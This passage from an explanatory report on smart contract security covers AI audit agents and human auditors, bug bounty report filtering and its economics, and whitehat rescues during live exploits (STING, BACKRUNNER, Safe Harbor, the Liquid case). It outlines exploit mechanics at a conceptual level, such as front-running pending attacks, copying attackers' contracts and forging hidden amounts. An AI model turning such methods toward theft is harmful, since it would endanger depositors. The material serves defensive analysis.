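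This result and the 110 failures are only about two months apart. A stronger model explains part of the change, but the tests also differed. On SCONE-bench, each model had eight attempts and plenty of starting money. Peng and colleagues' agents had to assemble the tokens for the attack themselves, often through a chain of loans and approvals, and this was one of the steps where they failed. For a team with a live contract, the newer result is safer to plan around, since a thief can also make eight attempts and borrow the money.

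Both benchmarks start from contracts known to be flawed, so they measure how often an agent succeeds when there is something to find. They don't show how many false reports it would produce on sound code, or how strongly a clean result suggests that a contract is sound.

### A blind comparison with human auditors

A November 2026 test by the audit firm Dedaub comes closer to the decision a customer has to make. Dedaub gave AI agents the code from eight of its past audits, without the reports. Each audit had taken two to four people between 4 and 30 working days, and together the audits had found 61 serious bugs, meaning Medium or above. Six of the projects, with 22 of the serious bugs, were in Solidity, the most common smart contract language.

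According to Mansouri's *AI Smart Contract Audit*, the typical agent found 45% of the serious bugs in those six, up from 23% when Dedaub first ran the test in June. Together, the agents found 73%. A single prompt to a leading model cost $13 to $22 per 10,000 lines of code. Dedaub's most elaborate pipeline, which maps the protocol, searches in several rounds and tries to prove each bug, found the most bugs and cost about $756 per 10,000 lines, still much less than several weeks of auditors' time.

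Dedaub's whole collection of agents found hardly more bugs than two agents would have if their mistakes were independent. If each agent finds 45% of the bugs, two independent agents would find 1 − 0.55² = 70%, and three would find 83%. Agents evidently tend to miss the same bugs, so a tenth AI reviewer adds much less than the second.

The agents also found 16 serious bugs that the auditors had missed. With two overlapping lists, the frog-counting method can estimate how many bugs are on neither. If the auditors and the agents worked independently, the number that both missed is the number only auditors found, times the number only agents found, divided by the number both found:

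| Severity | Found by both | Auditors only | Agents only | Estimated missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 6 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| High | 11 | 3 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Medium | 15 | 24 | 14 | 22 |

As with contests, the estimates are probably too low, but the pattern is useful. The two lists largely agree on Highs and Criticals but hardly agree on Mediums, and nearly as many Mediums may have remained as the agents found altogether. Mansouri says the Mediums the agents missed tended to involve business logic, accounting and the protocol's own rules. The rounding flaw in the lending contract is an accounting bug of this kind.

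Dedaub sells audits, and it ran each agent only once. It used audits from before its staff worked with AI, so the comparison doesn't measure what an auditor with an AI assistant would find. If the older reports were public, newer models may have been trained on some of them, which would exaggerate the improvement since June.

Mansouri advises keeping human auditors in charge of deciding whether code is ready to launch. This advice serves an audit firm's interests, but the figures support it, because a typical agent on its own would have missed more than half of the known serious bugs in the Solidity projects. The figures give equally strong support for running an AI scan before the auditors start, so that they don't spend their first week on bugs that a $20 prompt can find.

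A scan also goes out of date. Chaliasos and Pham (2026), in *AI meets Cryptography 2*, describe how their company's AI auditor found a critical flaw in OpenVM, a system that produces mathematical evidence that a program ran correctly. A dishonest user could have forged one of the checks. The company had scanned the code with two models and scanned it again when their successors came out. The AI supplied a candidate finding with a small working example, and people confirmed the flaw and worked out who was affected. A smart contract team could also rescan its deployed code each time a stronger model appears, because thieves will use the new model to scan the same code.

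### AI entrants in bounties and contests

AI reviewers also compete for real rewards. XBOW, an automated security tester, reported 285 vulnerabilities on HackerOne and became the first non-human entrant to top its US ranking. NYU's *An AI-driven pen tester became a top bug hunter on HackerOne* reports that Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, who leads the work, credits its success to a rule that no language model may confirm a finding; ordinary, deterministic programs do the checking instead.

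AI systems and people competed against each other in Sherlock's review of Heimdall V2, part of the software behind the Polygon blockchain. It was the first major use of Audit Engine, the service Sherlock launched publicly in August 2026. The more than 200 participants and systems included over 20 specialized AI auditors, general-purpose models and human researchers with their own AI tools. The guaranteed prize pool was more than $100,000, and Sherlock says the competition produced 217 valid findings. The company also reports that AI auditors were among the best at coverage, the share of all valid findings that a participant discovered, but that no single participant or method came close to the combined total.

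This account comes from Sherlock, which uses the same conclusion to sell Audit Engine. In its descriptions of the review, Sherlock doesn't break the 217 findings down by severity, say what share the best AI auditor found, or give the number of invalid reports. If most of the 217 were minor, the large gap between what each participant found and the total would matter much less. The general claim is still believable, since Dedaub's agents also found considerably more together than the typical agent did alone.

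Coverage is also limited because it is measured only against the flaws that participants found, so a reviewer with 100% coverage could still have missed a flaw that everyone else missed too. Each Audit Engine customer gets a report that scores every participant on more than 20 measures, but the underlying list of who found which flaw is the most useful thing to request. A team can use that list to estimate what the review missed, as it would after a contest, though it should count several agents built on the same model as one reviewer.

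### What became of the contest platforms

Code4rena ran more than 512 audits and collected 26,898 findings, 1,607 of them High, before it announced its closure in May 2026. Zellic had bought it in 2024, according to TodayOnChain's *Immunefi to absorb Code4rena bug bounty customers after shutdown decision*, and later promised to run its contests without platform fees "indefinitely". Immunefi agreed to take on its bounty customers and, AMBCrypto reports, to help transfer their rules, rewards and scope. Neither report gives a reason for the closure, though both mention that year's wave of thefts as background.

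Sherlock calls its own contests deprecated in its documentation, but its August announcement describes them as running alongside Audit Engine. Part of the documentation dates from October, so a team that wants an ordinary contest should ask Sherlock before planning a launch around one.

Audit contests are still being held. One for Firedancer, software for running the Solana blockchain, opened in spring 2026 with a pool of up to $1 million, according to Colosseum. The $50,000 contest with 896 entrants ended in November. Reading submissions may now be the organizer's main expense, because almost 900 people and any number of AI agents can enter.

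### The cost of reading reports

*Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (Oyama, Kamba and Ota, 2026) says Bugcrowd's queue of reports grew by 334% in three weeks. HackerOne had its busiest quarter ever in the third quarter of 2026, although *Navigating the AI Wave* (Lee, 2026) says the proportion of useful reports was improving. At Elastic's rate of 30 to 60 minutes per report, 500 reports take 250 to 500 hours.

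Kakavas reports in *Agents vs. agents* that Elastic has given part of this work to an AI agent, which costs about $2 per report and agrees with the human decision 85% of the time. A person still makes the final decision, which is wise because the 85% is hard to interpret without knowing how many reports were valid. In the KyberSwap contest, 113 of 116 reports were invalid, so a program that rejected every report unread would have agreed with the judge 97% of the time while missing all three valid ones. Buyers of such a tool would learn more from the proportion of valid reports it rejected, especially serious ones.

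General-purpose models also lack the information they need to judge a particular product. Nitu's *AI Scales Bug Bounty Reports. Product Knowledge Scales Triage* recommends giving them the product's architecture, known bugs, rules for duplicates and standards of evidence. For the lending team, this information would include the plan to add a second token. Without it, an AI judge would probably grade the rounding flaw Low again.

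### Four ways to keep bad reports out

Platforms have mostly responded by making it harder to submit a report. Oyama and colleagues list rule changes between 2023 and 2026, which fall into four main types:

| Rule | Example | What it deters | What it costs honest researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working proof of concept | GitHub, since May 2026 | Reports of flaws that don't exist | Extra hours of work, and some flaws can't be shown safely |
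| Deposit | Cantina | Guessing on a large scale | Money at risk |
| Submission cap | Immunefi: one report a day until the first paid one | Large numbers of reports from one new account | Delay for a newcomer with several findings |
| Track-record gate | The Node.js program on HackerOne | Reports from unknown accounts | Newcomers can't report at all |

Requiring a working proof suits smart contracts, since finders can run it on a private copy of the blockchain. The requirement works less well elsewhere. GitGuardian, a company that looks for leaked passwords and keys, reported private keys it had found in public. Reviewers closed the reports without payment because they wanted proof that the keys worked, which GitGuardian could have obtained only by breaking into someone's system.

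A deposit deters guessing if the platform can tell a guess from an honest mistake. Suppose each of a spammer's reports has a 1-in-1,000 chance of winning a $50,000 reward, so each report is worth $50 on average. If the platform keeps the deposit on 80% of invalid reports, any deposit above about $63 makes spamming unprofitable. Suppose a careful researcher's reports are valid 40% of the time, and the platform keeps the deposit on only 5% of the rest. With a $63 deposit, that researcher would lose less than $2 per report on average. Cantina refunds deposits on rejected reports made in good faith, which keeps careful researchers' losses low. A deposit still excludes people who don't have the money or can't easily send it, and a larger top reward needs a larger deposit.

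Submission caps are easy to avoid by opening more accounts, unless the platform also checks identities. Requiring a track record is harder to get around but shuts out the most people. A newcomer who can't report a flaw in ordinary software may just lose interest, but one who has found a way to empty a smart contract can still make money by stealing the funds.

The curl project, which maintains a widely used tool for transferring data over the internet, took the most drastic step by ending its bounty in January 2026 after a flood of AI-generated reports. Ending the reward removes the reason to submit guesses, but it also weakens the incentive to do careful work. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, had acknowledged months earlier that even reducing the reward would deter some highly skilled researchers.

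### Why a barrier can help attackers

All four rules make reporting more burdensome for researchers but add no burden for thieves, who never submit reports. Oyama and colleagues modeled the effects mathematically, extending *Merchants of Vulnerabilities*, a 2024 paper by Gal-Or, Hydari and Telang that treats a bounty as a race.

In that earlier model, the software's owner first chooses when to release it and how much to pay for reports of severe and minor flaws. Researchers and attackers then decide how hard to search. Less expert researchers look only for minor flaws, while experts compete with attackers to find the severe ones. Only the first to find a flaw benefits, because the owner pays only for the first report and repairs a flaw once an attacker has used it. Higher bounties lead experts to search harder, so attackers are less often the first to find a flaw.

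With n experts who each put in effort α, m attackers who each put in effort μ, and s = n + m, the chance that a particular expert reaches a severe flaw first is

P = (s − 1)α / (s[(n − 1)α + mμ]).

The bracket adds up the effort of that expert's rivals. The formula for an attacker has the same form. An expert chooses α to maximize KP(r + p) − ½cα², where K is the chance that a severe flaw remains, p is the bounty, r is the value of the reputation gained and c is a cost factor. An attacker does the same calculation with the value of the loot in place of r + p.

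An expert who doubles their effort doubles their chance of winning but quadruples their cost. At the best level of effort, the expected reward is twice the cost, so the expert's expected gain is ½cα².

Oyama and colleagues add a fixed cost of taking part, such as the time needed to write a proof. Experts join until the gain just covers this cost. The base case uses illustrative values in the model's own units, with K = 0.5, p = 20.46, r = 10, c = 2, ten attackers and loot worth 96. When the fixed cost rises from 0.1285 to 0.175, the number of experts falls from 25.81 to 8.79. Those who remain face fewer rivals, so each works about 17% harder, but the experts' total effort still falls by 60%.

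A successful attack costs the owner 30. Solving the equations for the owner's expected costs gives:

| Expected cost to the owner | Before the rule | After the rule | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damage from attacks | 8.646 | 12.211 | +3.565 |
| Bounties | 4.454 | 2.066 | −2.388 |
| Total, if reading reports is free | 13.100 | 14.277 | +1.177 |

The owner saves on bounties but loses more to attackers, who now win about 81% of the races instead of 58%.

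Reading reports isn't free, of course. The model assumes that the work grows in proportion to the experts' total effort, at a cost of β per unit. The rule reduces total effort by 5.575 units, so the owner's overall cost changes by

1.177 − 5.575β.

The rule still leaves the owner worse off by 0.062 at β = 0.2, breaks even at about β = 0.211, and saves 1.053 at β = 0.4.

After the rule, each remaining expert's chance of winning a race rises from 1.69% to 2.30%. Average earnings and success rates per researcher therefore improve while the software becomes less safe, so the platform may not notice the harm.

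An owner who can change the bounty has less use for such rules. If there are too many reports to read, the owner could lower the bounty to get fewer, without making it harder for everyone to take part. When Oyama and colleagues let the owner choose the best bounty both before and after adding the rule, the rule never saved money in the base case. At β = 0.2, the owner raised the bounty from 17.34 to 19.67 in response, but the pool still shrank from about 15 experts to 6 and the total cost rose from 14.558 to 14.993.

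### How far to trust the model

Every report in the model comes from an expert who is genuinely searching, so the model leaves out junk reports, which are the reason the rules exist. It shows how much expertise a barrier loses but omits the barrier's main benefit, so a real team can't use it to judge whether a rule is worthwhile overall. The value of β is also unknown for any actual program, and Oyama and colleagues don't claim to have measured it.

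The assumption that researchers and attackers race for the same flaws matters even more. Each report that the rule prevents saves the owner a bounty of 20.46 but costs the owner 30 if an attacker uses the flaw instead. If reading reports is free, the rule does harm only when more than 68% (20.46/30) of the lost reports lead to attacks. In the base case, almost all of them do. Real overlap is probably much lower. Oyama and colleagues cite RAND data in which the chance of someone else finding the same flaw was under 1% over 90 days and about 40% over 14 years.

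For smart contracts, however, the ratio of bounty to damage is very different. If a team pays bounties of 10% of the funds at risk, it loses money on the rule, before counting the time saved, when thieves exploit the bugs in more than one in ten of the lost reports. When the lending team's $500,000 cap applies to a $10 million pool, that threshold falls to one in twenty. Thieves also have good reason to study the same contracts as researchers, since both can see which ones hold the most money. The warning from the model may therefore apply better to protocols than to the software companies it was mostly written about.

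Oyama and colleagues offer a test that needs no estimate of β. A rule has certainly helped if it saved more, in bounties and reading time, than the cost of a breach multiplied by the fall in valid severe reports. Suppose a new deposit saves the lending team $60,000 a year while valid severe reports fall from three to two. With $10 million at risk, the savings are far too small to pass. The deposit may still have done no harm, since the missing report might never have led to a theft, but the team can't use the $60,000 to justify it. Waiting to see whether thefts increase is impractical, because in the base case the rise in attacks would become statistically detectable only after about 112 events, compared with about 13 for the fall in reports.

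In the model, a filter helps most when it removes bad reports without discouraging good researchers. Smart contract teams are unusually well placed to build one, because a finder can submit a script that a program runs on a copy of the blockchain before anyone reads the report. A check for profit, like SCONE-bench's, would have rejected the rounding report at launch, when each withdrawal earned less than its fee. Checking whether the script breaks a listed rule, such as D ≤ H + L, would have let the report through. A person would still have to make sure that the script didn't rely on an administrator's powers or an impossible starting balance. But a newcomer could bring a serious flaw to the team's attention within minutes without putting down a deposit, and someone sending in a hundred guesses would take up almost none of the team's time.

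## Rescuing funds during a live exploit

A team that checks every bounty report within minutes can still lose its pool if a thief finds the flaw first. Once a theft has begun, the only way to save the remaining money may be to take it before the thief does. A rescuer's chances depend largely on the time between the first sign of an attack and the last withdrawal. Some thefts take a single transaction, but in the lending example the thief needs about 556 to empty the pool, so a whitehat who recognizes the first few can still save most of the money.

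### Parity, the DAO and Nomad

In July 2017 a thief discovered that anyone could take over certain wallets created with Parity, a program for using Ethereum. These wallets were contracts that held money for several owners and paid out only when enough of them approved. To save on fees, each wallet relied on a shared library for most of its code. The library's function for naming a new wallet's owners should have worked only once per wallet, but it could be called again. The thief used it to become the sole owner of three wallets and emptied them, taking about 153,000 ether, worth roughly $30 million.

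Volunteers calling themselves the White Hat Group then used the same method on every vulnerable wallet they could find. They took about 377,000 ether, along with other tokens, and announced what they had done. They set up a new wallet for each owner, with the same settings but without the flaw, and returned the money there.

None of the owners had agreed to the rescue in advance. A warning detailed enough to help them would also have revealed to other thieves which wallets to empty. The rescue was possible because the money was in many separate wallets and the thief had emptied only three of them.

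Volunteers had tried something similar a year earlier with the DAO, an investment fund run by a smart contract. The contract paid out money before recording the payment, so a thief could withdraw again before the balance changed. The thief took about 3.6 million ether, roughly a third of the fund, and the volunteers used the same flaw to move most of the rest out of the thief's reach. The fund's rules locked the stolen ether for about four weeks. That gave Ethereum's developers time to persuade most of the network to adopt a changed ledger, which returned the money to investors. Those who refused kept the original ledger running as Ethereum Classic.

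Nomad, a bridge between blockchains, had no such delay in August 2022. After a faulty update, its contract accepted withdrawal messages without proof that they were genuine. Once the first theft appeared on the ledger, anyone could copy the transaction and substitute their own address. People using hundreds of accounts did so and took about $190 million. Some meant to return the money, and others presumably decided to later. Nomad published an address for returns and promised to treat anyone who sent back at least 90% as a whitehat. About $36 million, less than a fifth of the total, was returned.

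### Getting in front of a pending transaction

The Parity volunteers had to find the vulnerable wallets and empty them themselves. A program can sometimes prevent a theft while the attacker's transaction is still waiting in the mempool. On Ethereum, a block builder, usually a specialized company, moves waiting transactions into a new block about every 12 seconds. The builder also orders the transactions in the block and usually favors those that pay more.

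Because the mempool is public, a defender can run each pending transaction on a private copy of the blockchain to see what it would do. If an unknown account would end up with most of a lending pool's funds, the transaction is probably an attack. The defender then submits the same transaction, modified to send the funds to a safe address, and offers a higher fee. If the block builder puts the defender's transaction first, the attacker's transaction reaches an empty pool and fails.

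Traders developed front-running to make money. *Your Exploit is Mine* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2023) traces the term to Wall Street, where traders bought or sold ahead of other people's orders. The paper also describes a bot that accidentally stopped an attack on a service called Punk Protocol. The bot was built to copy profitable transactions, and it copied the attacker's. Its operator received the money and returned it.

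Attackers know about these bots and protect their code against them, as in the theft of about $2.3 million from Temple DAO in October 2022. Temple DAO's contract let users exchange an old deposit token for a new one but didn't check that the old token was genuine. The attacker created a worthless token, exchanged it and withdrew other people's deposits. In the slightly simplified version that Zhang and colleagues analyze, the attacker's contract ran only for one wallet. It also required a number that takes 10 to 30 minutes of computing to find, by which time the theft would be over. The contract disguised the address that would receive the money, so a bot couldn't simply replace it.

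Zhang and colleagues built STING to get around such protections. It starts with a pending transaction that another tool has identified as an attack, and traces the contracts the attacker set up beforehand. It then analyzes their compiled code and builds replacements that carry out the same theft without the protective checks, but send the money to the defender. STING works without identifying the flaw in the victim's contract, which saves a lot of time. Zhang and colleagues argue that false alarms do no harm, because STING can't build a counterattack from an innocent trade and so does nothing.

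In tests on 62 past attacks on Ethereum, including most of those from 2021 and 2022, STING countered 54 (87%) and each time secured all the money the attacker had taken. Simple copying worked against only 12.

These were replays that assumed the attack was already visible in the mempool and correctly identified. They also assumed that attackers wouldn't adapt to STING, though Zhang and colleagues expected an arms race. The 87% is therefore the success rate for building a counterattack once a defender has identified the attack.

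### Attacks that nobody sees coming

An attacker can avoid the mempool by sending a transaction straight to a block builder. The builder keeps this private transaction hidden until the block is ready, so nobody else can copy it in time. Ordinary traders also use private transactions to protect against front-running, so a defender can't treat secrecy alone as a sign of theft.

Shou, Ke and colleagues (2024) ran a defense based on STING for more than six months and found that it rarely had anything to intercept. Their paper, *BACKRUNNER*, then examines 158 attack transactions from 54 thefts between January 2023 and May 2024. Only 17 of the 158 (11%) were publicly visible before they took effect. Defensive bots intercepted 18, one more than the mempool records suggest was possible, and saved less than $31.5 million, or 8.7% of the total loss.

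If STING could counter 87% of visible attacks and only 11% were visible, it would stop between 9% and 10% of all attacks. That is close to what bots achieved in practice, although the two rates come from studies of different sets of attacks.

The 8.7% may be somewhat too low, because Shou and colleagues studied documented attacks with losses of at least $100,000, and an attack that a bot stopped completely might never have entered the sample. But this could hardly change the main result, because an attacker can avoid interception just by using a service that most builders already offer. Shou and colleagues put the share of blocks made by outside builders at more than 90%.

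### A bidding war over $3,000

When an attack is visible, several bots may try to intercept it. In September 2023, Shou and colleagues put $3,000 of assets into a deliberately vulnerable contract on Binance Smart Chain, a network that runs Ethereum-style contracts. They then attacked the contract with a public transaction and recorded what happened in the mempool.

At least six bots tried to get in first. They made 189 bids in less than 600 milliseconds and drove the fee rate from 10 to 60,000 units. At that rate, the fee consumed 80% of the money and left less than $500 to rescue. At the opening rate, the same transaction would have cost about 40 cents.

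If all six bots belonged to whitehats, the bidding was a waste, since any one of them could have saved nearly all the money for 40 cents. But a whitehat can't easily tell whether a rival bot belongs to a thief. An honest bidder is also at a disadvantage. Suppose a rescuer has to give back 90% and pay the fee from the rest. On $3,000, the rescuer can bid at most $300 without losing money, while a thief can bid almost $3,000. To beat a higher bid, the rescuer has to spend the owner's money on fees. The owner may still prefer getting $500 back to getting nothing, but would probably want a say in the decision.

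Fees might take a smaller share of a large rescue than of a trap holding $3,000, although bots can bid more when there is more to win. Across the 17 visible attacks in the main sample, more than 30% of the rescued money went on fees and payments to builders.

In a more expensive example from November 2026, an attack on a vault called sBOLD diverted $3.42 million in eight minutes. Radar Digital's *Ethereum* (2026) reports that a bot copied the exploit and withdrew $1.91 million, and that builders received $1.78 million, more than the original attacker kept. More than half of the diverted money therefore went to companies that had only decided the order of the transactions. A single case reported by a small outlet can't show how common such losses are, but it suggests that they can be large.

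### Copying the attacker's contract before it runs

Shou and colleagues concluded that a defender should act before or after the attack transaction instead of trying to overtake it. They built a tool called BACKRUNNER to do both.

Rescuers can act before a theft because attackers often work in two steps. They put an exploit contract on the blockchain, then trigger it with a separate transaction. The second transaction may be private, but the contract is public once it is on the blockchain. In 50 of the 54 thefts, the contract appeared at least one second before the attack, and sometimes minutes or days before. BACKRUNNER copies the contract, changes it to send the funds to a safe address, and uses the copy on the victim before the attacker does.

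A rescue can be difficult when the attacker's contract doesn't contain all the details of the attack. The contract used against the lending service Onyx had seven functions that outsiders could call. The right one needed three inputs: the caller's address, the amount to borrow, and a piece of text that the contract checked against its owner's address. A rescuer can easily find the caller's address by trying those stored in the contract, but the amount could be any of 2²⁵⁶ numbers, far too many to try.

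BACKRUNNER treats each missing detail as a hole in a broken program and fills it using methods from automatic program repair, in which software searches for a change that makes a faulty program pass its tests. Here the test is whether the modified exploit makes a profit for an address the defender controls. The search can use the results of failed attempts to choose better values, so it doesn't have to try every possibility.

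This approach gives no warning when the theft happens in the same transaction that creates the attacker's contract. In the Balancer theft of November 2025, most of the exploitation took place while the attacker's contract was starting up, so defenders had no finished contract to copy beforehand. A one-second gap between the contract's creation and the theft may also be too short to use. Attackers who know about the method can close the gap or leave more of the details out of the contract.

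Taking funds before an attack starts is harder to justify than front-running a theft, because the defender can't point to a thief's pending transaction. An exploit contract that nobody has used yet might belong to a thief, but it might also be another researcher's test. If the contract was deployed days ago, the defender has time to warn the team privately and should do that first, unless the team can't be reached or can't pause the protocol.

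### Protecting similar contracts after the first theft

The first theft is often followed by a larger one. An attack on the project INS20 took only $2,000, but later attacks took more than $692,000. At the currency exchange Curve, thieves first took $11 million, then more than $60 million from similar contracts. Many projects reuse one another's code or run the same contract on several blockchains, so thieves can learn from a published theft how to carry out the next one.

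BACKRUNNER looks for other contracts with the same weakness and adapts the exploit to each. In the Grok attack, the thief's contract contained four fixed numbers that worked only on the original victims. Hundreds of other contracts remained vulnerable, but a defender had to find four new numbers for each. The White Hat Group did much the same job by hand in 2017, although the Parity wallets were nearly identical, so the exploit didn't need to be adapted.

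If another project had copied the lending contract along with its rounding error, a rescuer could empty that project's pool as soon as the first theft became public. The rescuer would have the complete attack to work from, even if the thief had sent it privately. Another thief could use the same information, but the rescuer wouldn't have to start the race after the thief's transaction was already on its way to a builder.

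Shou and colleagues first estimated what a perfect version of each method could have saved. Acting on exploit contracts beforehand could have saved more than $115 million, and protecting contracts after an initial attack more than $246 million. They then reported two results for BACKRUNNER itself, which measure different things:

| | Replay of attacks from 2023 | Live use |
|---|---|---|
| Amount saved | More than $410 million | More than $11.2 million |
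| Period | One year | Two months |
| Main uncertainty | How many rescues would have worked against real competitors | How much thieves would otherwise have taken |

At its live rate, BACKRUNNER would save about $67 million in a year, roughly a sixth of the replay figure. The two periods had different attacks, so this ratio is only a rough guide, but the live figure should be lower because in a replay nobody else is bidding for the same money and the researchers know there is an attack to find.

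The replay figure also can't be read as a percentage of the losses in the sample of 158 attack transactions. If $31.5 million was 8.7% of those losses, they came to about $362 million, less than the $410 million supposedly rescued in the replay. The replay must therefore include other attacks or count money that was at risk but never stolen.

The live result, which covers 28 incidents averaging $400,000 each, is better evidence that the method works. But the total depends on the researchers' judgment that thieves would have taken the money, and ten of the 14 researchers worked for blockchain companies, some of which sell security services. A prospective buyer would also need to know how much reached the owners after fees, and how often the tool moved money when no theft was in progress.

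Thieves can use the technique too, so a good tool for adapting exploits speeds up thefts as well as rescues. Shou and colleagues date the first well-known case of one thief front-running another to December 2022, in an attack on a project called AES.

### The Safe Harbor agreement

A rescuer usually has to decide within minutes whether to take someone else's money and has no time to ask permission. The Security Alliance (SEAL), a nonprofit group of security researchers, wrote the Safe Harbor agreement so that a protocol can give permission in advance.

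The protocol adopts the agreement before anything goes wrong. The agreement lists the contracts it covers and specifies where rescuers should send the money. In the lending example, the team would publish an address that the lending contract doesn't control, so that an attacker can't use the same flaw to take the rescued money.

The permission applies only during an active exploit. Someone who finds a flaw that nobody is exploiting has to report it through the bounty. Acting on a thief's contract before the thief has used it is legally awkward, because it isn't clear that an attack is active yet. Protecting a similar contract after a theft elsewhere raises the same doubt, and that contract's owner may not have adopted the agreement.

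The rescuer must return the money within 72 hours. This deadline makes it harder to turn a rescue into a negotiation, because anyone who still holds the money afterward has broken the terms, even if they call themselves a whitehat.

The usual reward is 10% of the rescued money, up to $1 million, and the team sets these figures beforehand. A rescuer would earn $400,000 for rescuing $4 million, and the maximum of $1 million for rescuing $30 million.

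Whoever began the attack gets no protection. Without this exclusion, a thief who feared arrest could return 90% of the money and claim to have been a rescuer. Nomad offered nearly this deal in 2022, after it had lost the money and had little else to bargain with.

Like a bounty's promise not to sue, the agreement doesn't bind prosecutors, or other people whose money a rescuer takes by mistake. It still gives an honest rescuer much better evidence of permission than the Parity volunteers had. Balancer adopted it before the November 2025 theft, and a plan later put to its token holders offered whitehats 10% of what they had recovered.

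SEAL also runs an emergency hotline for protocols under attack. It faced a funding shortfall in November 2026, so a team shouldn't rely on the hotline alone for help.

### Why a rescue should pay no more than a report

The lending team caps its bounty at $500,000. If it also adopts the usual Safe Harbor reward, someone who rescues the full $10 million pool gets $1 million, twice as much as someone who reports the flaw before any theft. A dishonest finder could attack the pool from an anonymous account, then "rescue" it from an account with a good reputation.

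Suppose the finder has an 80% chance of being paid for either a report or a rescue, but only a 70% chance of beating other bots to the money once the attack is visible. Leaving aside legal risk, the finder can expect:

| Choice | Calculation | Expected payment |
|---|---|---|
| Report the flaw | 0.8 × $500,000 | $400,000 |
| Stage an attack, with a $1 million rescue cap | 0.7 × 0.8 × $1 million | $560,000 |
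| Stage an attack, with a $500,000 rescue cap | 0.7 × 0.8 × $500,000 | $280,000 |

With the higher cap, staging the attack pays better than reporting the bug whenever the finder's chance of winning the race is above 50%. Staging never pays better if the caps are equal, because reporting carries no risk of losing a race. The rule against rewarding whoever began the attack helps only if the team can connect the attacker's account to the rescuer's, which private transactions and anonymous wallets make hard.

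Even a finder who would never stage an attack might prepare a rescue, keep quiet about the flaw and wait for a thief, leaving depositors exposed in the meantime. The team can avoid rewarding this by never paying more for a rescue than for a report of the same flaw.

A very low rescue reward is also a problem, because honest rescuers may be unable to cover their fees. The team could repay documented fees separately, up to a published percentage of the money saved. For a $10 million pool, for instance, a 5% limit would let rescuers bid up to $500,000 beyond their own reward and stop them from spending 80% of the pool, although a thief could still outbid them.

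### The Liquid withdrawal

In September 2026 a group that called itself whitehats took about 4,000 bitcoin, then worth $320 million, from Liquid, a separate blockchain built by Blockstream. Exchanges and traders use Liquid to move bitcoin faster. Users lock bitcoin in a shared reserve and receive the same number of L-BTC tokens, which they can later exchange for bitcoin.

Liquid hides the amount of each payment. Its computers can still check that the hidden amounts balance, but that isn't enough to prevent forgery. Narula (2026), in *liquid hack*, gives the example of someone who spends 10 units and creates two new amounts, 4,010 and −4,000. The check passes because these add up to 10. The person then abandons the negative amount and keeps the 4,010 units, 4,000 of which didn't exist before.

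To prevent this, each payment comes with a proof that no amount is negative. Checking the proofs is slow, so Liquid's software, Elements, stores the results and reuses them. A bug in this process let the group pass off an invalid payment as one already checked. They created about 4,000 L-BTC from nothing and asked to exchange them for real bitcoin.

A withdrawal from the reserve needs approval from 11 of 15 signers. They approved this one because their software accepted the tokens as valid. The bitcoin then passed through SideSwap, a service authorized to handle withdrawals. Blockstream's *Liquid Security Incident* (2026) confirms nobody had stolen any keys.

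The amounts and dates below come mainly from TRM Labs' *2026's Biggest Hack To Date* (2026), Bitquery's *Liquid Network hack* and a Taiwanese report, 蕃新聞's *Liquid側鏈遭駭近2個月後補齊缺口 LBTC恢復1:1比特幣足額儲備* (2026):

| Date (2026) | Event | Bitcoin held by the group |
|---|---|---|
| September 6, 13:53 UTC | The group creates about 4,000 L-BTC | 0 |
| September 6, 14:28 UTC | The signers release the bitcoin | about 3,996 |
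| September 6, 18:30 UTC | The group's message "we are whitehats" appears | about 3,996 |
| September 7 | The group returns about 3,400 bitcoin | 598.5 |
| September 11 | Blockstream refuses to pay a 10% reward | 598.5 |
| November 2 | The reserve is full again, without the group's bitcoin | 598.5 |
| November 28 | The group moves the remaining bitcoin to new addresses | 598.5 |

Some of the group's behavior fits a rescue. They identified themselves within hours and promised to return most of the money. *'White hat' hackers take $47 million bounty after $320 million crypto theft* (Greig, 2026) reports that they asked Blockstream to fix the bug and update every computer on the network before they sent anything back. This condition was sensible because anyone else who knew of the bug could have taken the returned bitcoin again. They returned 85% after the fix.

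But there is no sign that anyone else was attacking Liquid at the time. The group started the attack after a day of practice on the network, according to Bitquery, and could have spent that day reporting the bug. They could have proved the bug was real by creating a single token. Instead they reduced the reserve from about 4,205 bitcoin to 197 and announced themselves four hours later.

Their claim to the remaining 15% is even weaker. Greig's report, published two days after the withdrawal, describes the 598.5 bitcoin as a reward, but Blockstream hadn't agreed to one. In a message that Narula reproduces, the group told Blockstream, "You SHALL pay 10% using your own money as bug bounty", and wrote that Liquid's users would otherwise lose 15%. Ten percent of the amount taken was about $32 million, more than three times the Wormhole reward. Blockstream refused, saying it didn't want to encourage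 people to extort open-source developers. CoinLab's *Liquid hackers move 598.5 stolen BTC for the first time* (2026) says Blockstream brought in law enforcement.

The group also accused Blockstream of spending too little on security for such a large system. Even if that was true, the threat targeted the users, who had no control over Blockstream's security budget. For about eight weeks, the reserve held too little bitcoin to pay every holder of L-BTC. TRM Labs estimated in September that the reserve covered about 86% of the tokens. Samson Mow, a director of the federation that runs Liquid, later said that Blockstream provided the money to fill the gap.

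Under the Safe Harbor terms, the group would have had no claim to a reward or protection, because it began the attack. It also kept part of the money for much longer than 72 hours and demanded far more than $1 million. Returning 3,400 bitcoin greatly reduced the damage, but the group was not protecting the owner, because it had taken nearly everything and withheld the last 15% to demand payment.

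### When a bot's operator decides afterward

Bots make the word "whitehat" harder to apply, because a bot copies any profitable transaction regardless of whose money it is. A bot stopped the Punk Protocol attack, but its operator had no plan to rescue anyone. The intervention became a rescue because the operator decided to return the money. The operator had no permission in advance but hadn't started the attack, and the owners were better off than they would have been without the bot.

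The bot in the sBOLD attack was in a similar position after it withdrew $1.91 million. If the $1.78 million that builders received all came from that sum, the operator had only about $130,000 left to return. Returning all of it would be honest but would hardly help the depositors. A protocol's owner therefore needs to ask about the money spent on fees as well as the money the operator kept.

Judging bot operators by what they return also lets them see how much trouble they are in before they decide whether to return the money. Some people who copied the Nomad theft may have sent the money back only because investigators could trace them. Offering amnesty can still be worthwhile, since depositors benefit whatever the reason for the return. But a team shouldn't treat everyone who accepts the offer as a trustworthy researcher or give them access to the code of its next release.

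### Buying time for a rescue

The defensive bots could not have prevented the Liquid theft by getting their own transactions processed first, as they usually do, because the withdrawal looked valid to the people and software that had to approve it. Delaying the withdrawal would have helped more, since the reserve paid out in one very large transaction about 36 minutes after the group created the false tokens.

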